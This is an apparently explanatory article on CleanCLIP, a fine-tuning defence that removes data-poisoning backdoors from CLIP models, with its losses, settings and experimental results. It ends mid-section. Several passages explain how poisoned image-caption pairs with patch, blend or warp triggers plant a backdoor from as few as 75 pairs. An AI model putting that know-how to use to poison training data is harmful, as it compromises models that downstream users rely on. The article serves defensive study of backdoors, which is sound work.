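# CleanCLIP: removing backdoors from CLIP by fine-tuning with cross-modal and within-modality losses

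## How a backdoor enters CLIP and how its removal is measured

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network that turns images and text into vectors so that a program can compare a picture with a sentence. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced the model, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. Nobody checks that much data by hand, so an attacker can plant a backdoor by adding a few pairs of their own. The trained model then behaves normally unless an image contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. It assigns images with the trigger to a class the attacker chose, called the target label.

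*CleanCLIP* (Bansal, Singhi and colleagues, 2023) is a method for removing such a backdoor after training. It fine-tunes the poisoned model (trains it a little further) on a modest set of clean image-caption pairs. It keeps CLIP's usual loss and adds a within-modality loss, which compares each image and each caption with an altered copy of itself.

### How CLIP compares images with text

CLIP has an image encoder, which maps a picture to a vector, and a text encoder, which maps a caption to a vector of the same dimension. The model rescales every vector to length 1, so only its direction matters. The inner product of two such vectors is their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

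Training works on batches. A batch of N pairs allows N² combinations of an image with a caption, of which N are real and N² − N are wrong. (Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768.) Write u_j for the vector of image j and v_j for the vector of its caption. The cross-modal loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle u_j, v_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle u_j, v_k\rangle/\tau)} + \sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle u_j, v_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle u_k, v_j\rangle/\tau)}\right)$$

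where τ is a temperature that training adjusts along with the encoders; a smaller τ magnifies differences in similarity. Many papers abbreviate this loss as MMCL, for multimodal contrastive loss.

Each fraction in the left-hand sum is the probability that the model gives to the true caption of image j, out of all the captions in the batch. Each fraction in the right-hand sum is the probability that it gives to the true image for a caption, out of all the images in the batch. The loss falls as these probabilities approach 1, so training pulls each image towards its own caption and pushes it away from the others. No term compares two images, so the loss brings images together only indirectly, through similar captions. CleanCLIP's within-modality loss adds a direct comparison between images.

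A trained CLIP model can sort images into classes without labelled examples of those classes, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a banana", and passes the captions through the text encoder. The model then encodes the test image and picks the class whose caption has the highest cosine similarity to it. Radford and colleagues' best model reached 76.2% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Using the template "A photo of a {label}." instead of the bare class name raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging over 80 templates added another 3.5.

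The classifier is just a set of caption vectors, so anyone who can move an image's vector next to the vector for "a photo of a banana" can make CLIP classify the image as a banana.

### How poisoned pairs plant the trigger

Before CLIP existed, *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described a traffic-sign classifier that could mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when the sign had a yellow Post-it note on it. The classifier lost less than 1% accuracy on ordinary signs. An attacker can backdoor such a classifier by putting wrong labels in its training data. CLIP's training images have captions instead of labels, and *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) was the first paper to study what an attacker could do with such data.

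The attack uses existing techniques. The attacker adds the trigger to some unrelated images, such as a dog, a harbour and a kitchen, and pairs each with a caption about the target, such as a banana. These pairs go into the training set among millions of clean ones. During training, the cross-modal loss pulls every triggered image towards its banana caption. Because the poisoned pairs have only the trigger and the banana in common, the image encoder can fit them all only by responding to the trigger and ignoring the rest of the picture. Clean pairs don't contain the trigger, so they do almost nothing to correct this, and the model's behaviour on ordinary images doesn't change.

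Carlini and Terzis point out that training can reduce the loss on a poisoned pair by moving either the image's vector towards the caption's or the caption's vector towards the image's. The second change would leave the image encoder unharmed, so they used many different captions containing the target word. The vectors of all those captions are harder to shift than the vectors of the triggered images, so training puts the backdoor in the image encoder.

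According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026), the attack changes the arrangement of the vectors as well as the boundaries between classes. In a model that Carlini and Terzis had poisoned, unrelated images with the trigger had an average cosine similarity of 0.78, against about 0.1 for unrelated images without it. Bansal and colleagues instead compared 500 ImageNet photographs with triggered copies of themselves. The average distance between a photograph and its copy corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.8 in an unpoisoned CLIP and 0.19 in the poisoned one. In the poisoned model, triggered images matched the banana caption, but their vectors were far from those of clean banana photographs, which stayed with the other clean photographs.

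Very few poisoned pairs are enough to plant a backdoor in CLIP. Most of the experiments on CleanCLIP use Conceptual Captions (CC3M), a set of about 3 million image-caption pairs. With 75 poisoned pairs in the set, or 0.0025% of the data, Bansal and colleagues trained a model that assigned 95.26% of triggered test images to "banana". With 1,500 poisoned pairs, their usual number, the figure was 99.94%.

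Carlini and Terzis had reported a weaker attack on the same dataset, with about 50% success from 300 poisoned pairs. The studies differ in their triggers and in the length of training (64 passes over the data versus 30), and neither isolates the cause. One possible cause is the captions. Bansal and colleagues wrote theirs in the form "a photo of a banana", which zero-shot classification also uses, whereas Carlini and Terzis took theirs from the training data. Carlini and Terzis also averaged over 32 trained models for each setting, while the 95.26% comes from a single model. The exact number is uncertain, but both studies agree that the attack needs hundreds of poisoned pairs or fewer, out of millions.

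Adding clean data does not reliably weaken the backdoor either. When Carlini and Terzis kept the number of poisoned pairs at 300 and varied the dataset from 50,000 to 3 million pairs, the strength of the backdoor hardly changed. Larger models were easier to poison than small ones. In their 2023 workshop slides, Bansal and colleagues cite a cost estimate of 60 dollars from later work by Carlini and others on poisoning web-scale datasets.

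### The four standard triggers

Bansal and colleagues tested CleanCLIP against four attacks taken from work on ordinary image classifiers, and later studies have mostly started with the same four.

- BadNet puts a small, visible patch on the image. The name comes from Gu and colleagues; in the CleanCLIP experiments the patch consists of random pixel values.
- Blended mixes a faint pattern into the whole image, an idea from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. Here too the pattern is random noise.
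- WaNet adds nothing to the image and instead bends it slightly, as if someone had printed it on rubber and stretched it. In an inspection test by Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, people misjudged 38.6% of the warped images, against 8.7% of images with a patch.
- The label-consistent attack puts a patch only on images whose captions already mention the target, and leaves those captions alone. An inspector who reads the pairs finds no mismatch between picture and text.

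BadNet and Blended, as set up here, are both noise triggers: their pixel values follow no regular pattern.

Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019) found in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* that the plain label-consistent attack, which adds a trigger to correctly labelled images, fails on ordinary classifiers. Even when they put the trigger on a quarter of the target class's images, only one class in their experiment passed 50% attack success. They explained that the classifier can already recognise these images from their content, so it has little reason to learn the trigger. They had to distort the images first to make them hard to recognise. Bansal and colleagues used undistorted images and still reached 83.58% attack success on CLIP, compared with over 99% for each of the other three attacks.

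### What the defender has to work with

The defender in these studies has the weights of a trained model and a trusted set of image-caption pairs, much smaller than the pretraining data. They do not know what the trigger looks like, which class is the target or how many poisoned pairs the training set contained. In practice they may not know whether the model has a backdoor. Checking its accuracy on held-out images does not reveal a backdoor, because a backdoored model is still accurate on them. Gu and colleagues had already made this a requirement of their attack.

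The poison may come in through scraped training data. An attacker can also download a public CLIP model, fine-tune it on poisoned pairs and upload the result under a harmless-looking name. Bansal and colleagues tried this second route and found that it worked.

Training a new model from scratch would solve the problem if the defender could afford it and had enough clean data. The largest ResNet-based CLIP of Radford and colleagues took 18 days to train on 592 GPUs. Verma, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) point out in *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective* that retraining would still be prohibitively expensive even if a poison-free dataset became available.

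Cleaning a finished model is a different task from protecting a model during pretraining. Protection methods filter out suspicious image-text pairs or change the training procedure so that the model does not learn the trigger. They require control of the training run, which someone who has downloaded a finished model does not have. Verma and colleagues chose to study CleanCLIP because it was the only defence they surveyed for such models that could be applied after training.

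The defender's weakest assumption is probably that the cleaning data can be trusted. Bansal and colleagues took their clean pairs from CC3M and assumed that the copy they had downloaded in January 2022 was free of tampering. That is reasonable in a laboratory, where the researchers add the poison themselves. It is less reasonable for a company that scrapes its cleaning data from the same web where its model's poisoned training data came from.

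### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Two numbers describe the state of a model. Clean accuracy is the share of images without the trigger that the model classifies correctly; in this literature that usually means zero-shot on the ImageNet validation set. The attack success rate is the share of images with the trigger that the model assigns to the target label. Tsipras and colleagues define it as a conditional probability,

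$$\Pr\left[f(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \mid y \neq y_{\text{target}}\right]$$

where f is the model, T adds the trigger to image x, and y is the true class. The condition leaves out images that belong to the target class anyway, since calling a banana a banana is no success for the attacker. Bansal and colleagues follow this definition. Verma and colleagues put the trigger on all the validation images, bananas included, which with 1,000 equally large classes can shift the result by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

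Suppose a test set has 1,000 photographs in ten classes, 100 of them bananas. The tester measures clean accuracy on all 1,000 photographs without the trigger. To measure the attack success rate, the tester adds the trigger to the 900 photographs that show something else and counts how many the model classifies as "banana".

| Model (invented figures) | Correct without trigger, of 1,000 | Clean accuracy | "Banana" with trigger, of 900 | Attack success rate |
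|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 600 | 60% | 891 | 99% |
| Cleaned | 580 | 58% | 27 | 3% |
| Ruined: labels everything "dog" | 100 | 10% | 0 | 0% |

The ruined model ranks best of the three on attack success alone. Any treatment that damages the encoders badly enough will break the link between trigger and target, along with every other link the model has learned. An attack success rate is therefore nearly useless without the matching clean accuracy. For example, when Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned a model poisoned with BadNet on the within-modality loss alone, attack success fell below 1%, but clean accuracy dropped from 19.06% to 13.05%.

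Verma and colleagues count a model as cleaned when attack success is 5% or lower, and they report the best clean accuracy achieved within that limit. The 5% limit is a convention, but it makes different treatments comparable.

A defender can measure only clean accuracy, because computing the attack success rate requires the trigger, which the defender doesn't have. A researcher who has the trigger can track both numbers and stop the cleaning at the best moment. Published results may therefore look somewhat better than what a user would get.

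The significance of a drop in clean accuracy also depends on the starting accuracy. CLIP models trained on CC3M alone classify only about 16 to 19% of ImageNet correctly, while OpenAI's public model, with a comparable image encoder and 400 million training pairs, classifies 59.6% correctly. A drop of three percentage points is about a sixth of the CC3M models' accuracy and about a twentieth of the OpenAI model's.

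## The fine-tuning recipe, step by step

Fine-tuning with CleanCLIP needs no class labels and none of the original pretraining data. It produces an ordinary CLIP model with the same two encoders and new weights, so the user can replace the old model with it directly.

### One update

The defender loads the image encoder and the text encoder with their poisoned weights and leaves both open to change. Fine-tuning then repeats these steps:

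1. Draw a batch of N clean image-caption pairs.
2. Make an altered copy of each image with a program called AutoAugment.
3. Make an altered copy of each caption with a program called EDA.
4. Pass the images and their altered copies through the image encoder, and the captions and their altered copies through the text encoder. Rescale all 4N vectors to length 1.
5. Compute the cross-modal loss from the original images and captions. Compute the within-modality loss by comparing images with altered images and captions with altered captions.
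6. Add the two losses, each multiplied by its weight, and change both encoders slightly in the direction that lowers the total.

With a batch of 64 pairs, step 4 produces 256 vectors. Step 5 needs three 64-by-64 similarity tables, which compare images with captions, images with altered images, and captions with altered captions. Ordinary CLIP fine-tuning needs only the first table and half the vectors, so a CleanCLIP update takes roughly twice as much computation.

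### How AutoAugment alters an image

Image classifiers usually train on slightly changed copies of their images (shifted, flipped or recoloured) so that they learn to ignore such changes. Researchers used to choose the changes by hand. *AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018) used a search program instead. For each dataset, the program tried about 15,000 sets of changes, training a small network with each, to find those that gave the highest accuracy on held-out images.

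The search produces a policy, which is a list of 25 short instructions. Each time an image appears in a batch, AutoAugment picks one instruction at random. An instruction consists of two operations in a fixed order, each with a probability and, where it applies, a strength. For example, one instruction from a policy for photographs of house numbers slants the image sideways with probability 0.9 at strength 7 out of 10, then inverts the colours with probability 0.8. This instruction has a 72% chance of applying both operations, a 26% chance of applying just one, and a 2% chance of leaving the image unchanged. Because AutoAugment picks again each time, ten passes over the data can produce ten different altered copies of the same image.

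The harmless changes vary with the type of picture. Colour inversion is common in the policies for house numbers, where only the contrast between digit and background matters, but almost never appears in those for CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday photographs. The policies found by the search on ImageNet use mostly colour changes, along with rotation.

Bansal and colleagues used the ready-made AutoAugment in PyTorch, a standard software library, so a defender does not have to repeat the search for augmentation policies, which Cubuk and colleagues put at 15,000 GPU hours for ImageNet. Bansal and colleagues do not say which policy they loaded, but the ImageNet one would be the natural choice for web photographs.

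Cubuk and colleagues optimised their search only for better classifiers. None of the 16 operations they considered adds a patch of random pixels to an image. The altered copies in CleanCLIP therefore don't simulate a BadNet trigger, and fine-tuning doesn't directly train the encoder to ignore one.

### How EDA alters a caption

Wei and Zou (2019) proposed EDA ("easy data augmentation") for training text classifiers on small datasets. For each sentence, the program picks one of four operations at random. The table applies each operation to a caption from the workshop slides of Bansal and colleagues. The synonym example is theirs, and the other three follow Wei and Zou's rules.

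| Operation | What the program does | "A cat against a black background" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym replacement | Replaces a word with a synonym | "A kitten against a black background" |
| Random insertion | Puts a synonym of some word at a random position | "A cat against kitten a black background" |
| Random swap | Exchanges two words | "A background against a black cat" |
| Random deletion | Removes each word with a small probability | "A cat against black background" |

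Synonym replacement and insertion skip stop words such as "a" and "the". The parameter α controls how much a sentence changes. Deletion removes each word with probability α, and the other three operations each change αl words in a sentence of l words. Wei and Zou found that α = 0.1 worked well for all four operations. High values of α made deletion and synonym replacement harmful because the sentence lost its meaning.

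The CleanCLIP paper doesn't give a value for α, the fraction of words to change in a caption. If α is 0.1, a six-word caption calls for 0.6 of a word to change, so the program has to round up to change anything. Random deletion, which removes each word with probability 0.1, leaves all six words in place about 53% of the time.

Altering a caption sometimes changes its meaning. Swapping two words can turn "a dog chasing a cat" into "a cat chasing a dog", and the within-modality loss then trains the text encoder to give both sentences similar vectors. Wei and Zou checked for this problem by encoding altered product reviews with a small network, and found that most of the resulting vectors were close to those of the original reviews. But their task was to tell praise from criticism, where word order matters less than it does in describing a scene. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet would probably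 not reveal the harm either, since its captions name a single object.

### The within-modality loss and the total

As before, u_j is the vector of image j and v_j the vector of its caption. Write ũ_j and ṽ_j for the vectors of their altered copies. The within-modality loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{within}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle u_j, \tilde{u}_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle u_j, \tilde{u}_k\rangle/\tau)} + \sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle v_j, \tilde{v}_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle v_j, \tilde{v}_k\rangle/\tau)}\right)$$

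Many papers abbreviate self-supervised learning as SSL. Each fraction on the left is the probability the model gives to an image's own altered copy among all the altered images in the batch. Each fraction on the right is the same probability for captions. The loss is low when every image is close to its own altered copy and far from those of other images, and likewise for captions.

The formula has the same structure as the cross-modal loss, with the same temperature τ and average over 2N terms, so the two losses are on a common scale. With a batch of 64, a model that could not tell the candidates apart would get log 64, or about 4.16, on either loss.

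The image half of the within-modality loss compares image vectors only with each other, and the caption half does the same for caption vectors. Each half therefore updates only its own encoder and the shared temperature. Only the cross-modal loss keeps a photograph of a banana near the caption "a photo of a banana", so clean accuracy suffered when Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned on the within-modality loss alone.

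The total that fine-tuning minimises is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CleanCLIP}} = \lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}} + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{within}}$$

where λ1 and λ2 are positive weights that the defender chooses. If λ2 were 0, the recipe would be ordinary CLIP fine-tuning on clean data. To find out how much of the cleaning comes from the added loss, a researcher can therefore run the same fine-tuning with and without it and compare the two models.

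Earlier researchers had combined a within-modality loss with CLIP's cross-modal loss during pretraining to get better image encoders, as Bansal and colleagues acknowledge. CleanCLIP's contribution was to fine-tune an already trained model with both losses to remove a backdoor.

### A batch of two pairs

This example uses invented similarities for a batch with images I1 and I2, captions T1 and T2, and a temperature of 0.5. I1 has a similarity of 0.6 with its own caption and 0.2 with the other one. Dividing by the temperature gives 1.2 and 0.4, whose exponentials are 3.320 and 1.492. The probability of the right caption is therefore 3.320 / (3.320 + 1.492) = 0.690, and its negative logarithm is 0.371.

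The other seven terms work the same way:

| Item | Compared with | Similarity to right partner | Similarity to wrong partner | Probability of right partner | Negative log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I1 | captions | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.690 | 0.371 |
| I2 | captions | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.690 | 0.371 |
| T1 | images | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| T2 | images | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.646 | 0.437 |
| I1 | altered images | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.769 | 0.263 |
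| I2 | altered images | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.769 | 0.263 |
| T1 | altered captions | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.690 | 0.371 |
| T2 | altered captions | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.832 | 0.184 |

The cross-modal loss is the average of the first four values in the last column, 0.373. The within-modality loss is the average of the last four, 0.270. Calculated from the unrounded losses, the total is 0.644 with both weights at 1 and 2.536 with λ2 = 8.

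Raising λ2 from 1 to 8 increases the total without moving the vectors, so the larger total does not mean that the model is worse. The higher λ2 does change the direction of the next update. How fast the total falls as two vectors' similarity rises measures the pull between them. For I1 and its own caption, this rate is 0.289, counting both terms in which that pair is the correct match. For I1 and its altered copy, it is 0.116 at λ2 = 1 and 0.926 at λ2 = 8. The pull towards the caption is therefore about two and a half times as strong as the pull towards the altered copy at λ2 = 1, but only about a third as strong at λ2 = 8.

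The temperature of 0.5 keeps the arithmetic readable. At 0.05, the same similarities would give losses below 0.001, because the model would assign each correct partner a probability close to 1.

### Why the authors expected it to work

The backdoor links a visual pattern to a word only because an attacker paired them. Bansal and colleagues reasoned that if the model also has to learn about images from images alone and about captions from captions alone, an image's vector should come to depend on what the picture shows, and the link should weaken. They kept the cross-modal loss so that the genuine links between pictures and words survive. This was an argument for trying the method, and researchers have since tested parts of it.

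### Default settings

Bansal and colleagues cleaned their models with 100,000 pairs from CC3M, about 3.3% of the pretraining data. They made ten passes over these pairs in batches of 64, or about 15,600 updates. They gave the cross-modal and within-modality losses a weight of 1 each.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, rises to 0.00001 over the first 50 updates (the warmup) and then falls towards zero along a cosine curve. The optimiser is AdamW, which scales the step for each weight by the recent size of its gradients. Because of this scaling, multiplying λ1 and λ2 by the same number would change almost nothing, so their ratio matters much more than their size. Raising λ2 to 8 shifts the updates towards reducing the within-modality loss, at the expense of the cross-modal one, rather than making them eight times as large.

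Bansal and colleagues also poisoned OpenAI's public CLIP model, then fine-tuned it with more data and a tenth of the learning rate they used for the CC3M models. They don't explain the smaller rate, but it makes sense as a precaution, because OpenAI's model is far more accurate than the CC3M models and could lose more accuracy from large changes.

| Setting | Pretraining on CC3M | Cleaning a CC3M model | Cleaning OpenAI's CLIP |
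|---|---|---|---|
| Image-caption pairs | about 3 million | 100,000 | 250,000 |
| Passes over the data | 64 | 10 | not restated |
| Batch size | 128 | 64 | not restated |
| Highest learning rate | 0.0005 | 0.00001 | 0.000001 |
| Warmup updates | 10,000 | 50 | 50 |
| Total updates | about 1.5 million | about 15,600 | about 39,000 if the defaults apply |

Cleaning a model pretrained on CC3M takes about 1% as many updates as the pretraining did, with batches half the size and a peak learning rate fifty times lower. Bansal and colleagues pretrained on two GPUs, so almost anyone who can fine-tune a model can do the cleaning.

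These numbers are a starting point for a defender. Bansal and colleagues changed λ2 and the learning rate in some of their experiments, and Verma and colleagues later reported that even extensive tuning did not make the recipe work for models pretrained with stronger objectives.

### Cleaning without the trigger

None of the 100,000 clean pairs contains the trigger, so the model never encodes a triggered image during fine-tuning, and the loss doesn't measure how it would respond to one. Two models could therefore have the same loss on the clean pairs even if only one of them still had its backdoor.

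Any removal of the backdoor is therefore a side effect. The encoder uses the same weights for all images, so an update that improves its handling of clean images also changes its response to images with the trigger. Nothing steers that change towards the correct class, and its size may depend on how much the features that detect the trigger overlap with those that clean images activate.

The recipe runs for a fixed number of passes over the data because the training loss doesn't indicate whether the backdoor is gone and therefore can't be used to decide when to stop.

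Methods that use the trigger itself can be more direct. In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025) fine-tune the poisoned model on 1,500 triggered pairs to find which way its weights move, then shift the weights in the opposite direction. They class CleanCLIP among the defences that use only clean images, and argue that such defences tend to need more data and longer training, which makes the model more likely to lose what it had learned. Their method needs the trigger or a reconstruction of it, while CleanCLIP assumes the defender has neither.

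### No search for poisoned pairs

CleanCLIP runs after pretraining, on image-caption pairs the defender already trusts, and every pair in a batch counts equally. It does not detect, filter or down-weight suspicious data. The January 2026 survey *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* wrongly describes it as a two-stage defence that runs during pretraining, first flagging pairs whose image and caption are abnormally similar, then altering those pairs and reducing their influence on the loss.

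The mistake may come from experiments that Bansal and colleagues ran as alternatives to their method. They had noticed that during pretraining the similarity between image and caption rises much faster for poisoned pairs than for clean ones, and they tried to use this to find the poisoned pairs. In one test, they used a training set of 1.5 million pairs, 1,000 of which carried the Blended trigger, and flagged the 5,000 pairs with the highest similarity after eight passes. Only 368 of the flagged pairs were poisoned. Training with an extra term that pushed the similarity of the flagged pairs towards zero still left an attack success rate of 98.53%, because the 632 poisoned pairs they missed were enough to plant the backdoor.

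The error affects the survey's conclusions. One weakness it lists is that an attacker could design a trigger to evade CleanCLIP's similarity filter, but CleanCLIP has no such filter, so an attack has to survive the fine-tuning instead. The survey also contrasts CleanCLIP's supposed filtering with the altered captions of a later method, CleanerCLIP, although CleanCLIP alters captions too.

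## The original experiments and their results

Bansal and colleagues presented CleanCLIP at ICCV, a computer vision conference, in October 2023. In most of their experiments, they trained a CLIP model on poisoned data, cleaned it with the method above, and measured attack success before and after.

### The poisoned models

The experiments used a separate CLIP model for each of the four attacks. Every model was trained from scratch on CC3M, with a ResNet-50 (a 50-layer convolutional network) as the image encoder and a transformer as the text encoder. The training data always contained 1,500 poisoned pairs, about 0.05% of the total, and the target label was always "banana".

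The BadNet patch is 16 by 16 pixels and appears at a random place in each image. It covers about half a percent of a 224-by-224 image, the usual input size for this kind of CLIP model. Blended turns an image x into 0.8x + 0.2n, where n is an image of random values between 0 and 1. The label-consistent attack uses much the same patch as BadNet, so the four attacks involve three kinds of trigger: a noise patch, noise over the whole image, and WaNet's warp.

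The test images came from the ImageNet validation set, which has 50 photographs for each of its 1,000 classes. Excluding the banana class leaves 49,950 photographs for measuring attack success.

### Before and after cleaning

With the default settings, Bansal and colleagues obtained these results (all in %):

| Attack | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
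|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 19.06 | 18.10 | 99.94 | 10.46 |
| Blended | 18.33 | 18.14 | 99.45 | 7.2 |
| WaNet | 18.83 | 18.69 | 99.17 | 0.1 |
| Label-consistent | 19.33 | 18.99 | 83.58 | 11.08 |

Clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in every case, so damage to the model does not explain the drop in attack success. The same fine-tuning without the within-modality loss left BadNet's attack success rate at 99.8%.

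Only the WaNet backdoor is gone, though. The other three models exceed the 5% limit on attack success that Verma and colleagues later used. At an attack success rate of 10.46%, the model still labels about 5,200 of the 49,950 photographs as bananas when someone adds the patch. An attacker who tries the patch on ten random photographs has about a two-in-three chance of at least one success. CleanCLIP made the attack much less reliable, but "erasing", the word used in the paper's abstract, is too strong for three of the four models.

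### A linear classifier on the cleaned encoder

Zero-shot classification uses both encoders, so attack success could fall because the vector for the "banana" caption has moved while the vectors for triggered images have stayed where they were. Bansal and colleagues ran a test without the text encoder. They kept the image encoder fixed and trained a linear classifier on its output, using clean, labelled ImageNet images. The classifier scores each class with a weighted sum of the numbers in the image's vector.

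The linear classifier assigned 89.81% of triggered images to "banana" when it used the encoder poisoned with BadNet, and 3.73% when it used the cleaned encoder. Clean accuracy was about 40% in both cases. The image encoder itself must therefore respond differently to the patch after cleaning. The paper reports similar behaviour for the other attacks but gives no figures.

The 89.81% figure also shows a risk to people who download a CLIP model and train their own classifier on top of it. Even if all their labelled images are clean, the backdoor will still work, because it is in the encoder they left unchanged.

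### Cleaning OpenAI's model

A model with 19% accuracy on ImageNet has little practical use, so Bansal and colleagues also tried the method on OpenAI's public ResNet-50 CLIP. They couldn't poison its pretraining, so they inserted the backdoor by fine-tuning the model on 500,000 CC3M pairs, 1,500 of which carried the BadNet trigger. Attack success rose from 0% to 94.6%, and clean accuracy fell from 59.6% to 58.4%.

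A cleaning run with 100,000 CC3M pairs and the default recipe reduced attack success to 17.2%, but it also reduced clean accuracy to 51.9%, 6.5 percentage points below the poisoned model. By contrast, the CC3M models in the table above each lost less than one point.

More of the attack survived cleaning in this experiment than on the small CC3M model, where BadNet still had a 10.46% success rate after cleaning. This experiment is the most realistic in the paper, but its result is the weakest of the main results and it covers only one trigger.

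### Defences during pretraining

When this work began, no one had published a defence for CLIP to compare CleanCLIP with, so the researchers built some baselines themselves. Two of these work during pretraining on the poisoned data, and a third fine-tunes the pretrained model on labelled images. The table gives attack success in %, and the last column gives the range of clean accuracy across the four attacks.

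| Defence | BadNet | Blended | WaNet | Label-consistent | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-modal and within-modality loss during pretraining | 90.72 | 99.16 | 88.42 | 0.01 | 16.6–18.5 |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning during pretraining | 99.89 | 99.41 | 99.74 | 88.20 | 18.4–19.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on 50,000 images | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 40.4–41.4 |

The combined loss failed against three of the four attacks when Bansal and colleagues used it from the start of pretraining. Unlike CleanCLIP's fine-tuning data, the pretraining data contains poisoned pairs, so the cross-modal loss keeps reinforcing the link between the trigger and "banana". The within-modality loss probably does little to oppose this. It compares a triggered image with an altered copy that usually still contains the trigger, so the encoder can achieve a low loss without ignoring the trigger.

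The 0.01% for the label-consistent attack is harder to explain, and the paper doesn't offer an explanation. One possible explanation, based on what Turner, Tsipras and Mądry found for ordinary classifiers, is that a model with better image features may rely less on the patch because it can already match a picture of a banana to its caption. This is only a guess, since the number comes from a single trained model.

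Someone who added the within-modality loss to pretraining to improve accuracy would get little protection from backdoors. Verma and colleagues also found that CleanCLIP then fails to clean the resulting model.

Anti-Backdoor Learning is a 2021 method for ordinary classifiers. It flags the training examples with the lowest loss, on the theory that a network learns poisoned examples fastest, and then trains the network to unlearn them. Bansal and colleagues changed the way it flags examples. They ran all the training pairs through OpenAI's unpoisoned CLIP and flagged the 10,000 pairs with the lowest similarity between image and caption. A clean model knows nothing of the link between trigger and banana, so a photograph of a harbour captioned "a photo of a banana" should get a low score. Pretraining then minimised

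$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ABL}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}}(C) + \frac{\alpha}{|F|}\sum_{j \in F}\langle u_j, v_j\rangle^2$$

where F is the set of flagged pairs, C is the rest of the data, and α is a weight. The extra term pushes the similarity of each flagged pair towards zero.

The filter caught 64.66% of the BadNet pairs and 54.26% of the Blended ones. This left about 530 and 690 poisoned pairs in the normal training data, and in the paper's experiments, 75 were enough for 95% attack success. To leave fewer than 75, the filter would have to catch more than 95% of the poisoned pairs. It caught only 3 of the 1,500 label-consistent pairs, as expected, since their captions are correct.

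The other method for detecting poisoned pairs, which flagged the pairs with the highest similarity early in training, did no better on the WaNet attack. It found 168 of 1,000 poisoned pairs, and attack success stayed at 99.35%.

Filtering may still work despite these results. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) tested several filters on CLIP models trained on poisoned CC3M data. They scored each filter by the chance that it ranks a random poisoned pair as more suspicious than a random clean one, so random guessing would score 50%. With a ResNet-50, the loss-based rule of Anti-Backdoor Learning scored between 28% and 64%, depending on the attack. Huang and colleagues suggest that the loss is too noisy for this because, in contrastive training, a pair's loss depends on the other pairs in the batch.

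Methods that detect isolated points did far better. When poison is rare, a batch usually contains at most one or two triggered images, so a triggered image's nearest neighbours are distant clean images. A detector that compares each image's distance to its neighbours with those neighbours' distances to their own neighbours scored 97% or more on every attack with the ResNet-50. When Huang and colleagues removed the most suspicious 10% of the data and retrained from scratch, attack success fell below 1% for most triggers.

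So Anti-Backdoor Learning was a weak baseline, though a reasonable choice in early 2023. CleanCLIP outperformed it, but we can infer little from that about how CleanCLIP compares with good filtering. Filtering does require retraining from scratch, which took about 100 GPU hours per model in this experiment.

### Fine-tuning on labelled images

Training the poisoned image encoder as an ordinary classifier reduced attack success more than any other method in the paper, including CleanCLIP. Bansal and colleagues made ten passes over 50,000 labelled photographs, 50 from each ImageNet class, with a peak learning rate ten times that of CleanCLIP. Attack success fell to zero for three attacks and to 0.17% for the fourth.

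Neither the number of poisoned pairs in the pretraining data nor the size of the labelled set made a real difference to attack success. It was also zero with only 5,000 or 10,000 labelled images, although clean accuracy dropped to 12.7% and 21.9%. The authors suspect that the encoder forgets much of its pretraining. The result with 5,000 images is therefore ambiguous, because a badly damaged model would also have a low attack success rate. This is less of a concern with 50,000 images, where accuracy was 41%.

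Like the supervised fine-tuned model, the linear classifier learned from clean, labelled ImageNet images and had about the same clean accuracy. But on the poisoned encoder, its attack success rate was still 89.81%. The main difference is that supervised fine-tuning also changes the encoder.

The 41% isn't comparable with CleanCLIP's 18%, since it comes from a classifier trained on the same classes used in the test. The fine-tuned classifier can sort images into 1,000 fixed classes, but nothing in its training keeps its image vectors close to the matching captions, so the user can't rely on it to search by text or to handle a new class from a written description. Supervised fine-tuning is probably better for someone who has the labels and only wants a classifier for a known list of classes, while CleanCLIP is for people who want to keep the link between images and text.

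### The amount of poison

Bansal and colleagues varied the number of BadNet pairs in CC3M, and separately kept 1,500 BadNet pairs and shrank the training set. They used λ2 = 8 for the varying poison counts and refer to the same settings for the smaller training sets, which is why the 3-million-pair model with 1,500 poisoned pairs ends at 7.7% here and not at 10.46%. Sorted by the share of poisoned data, the two experiments form one series:

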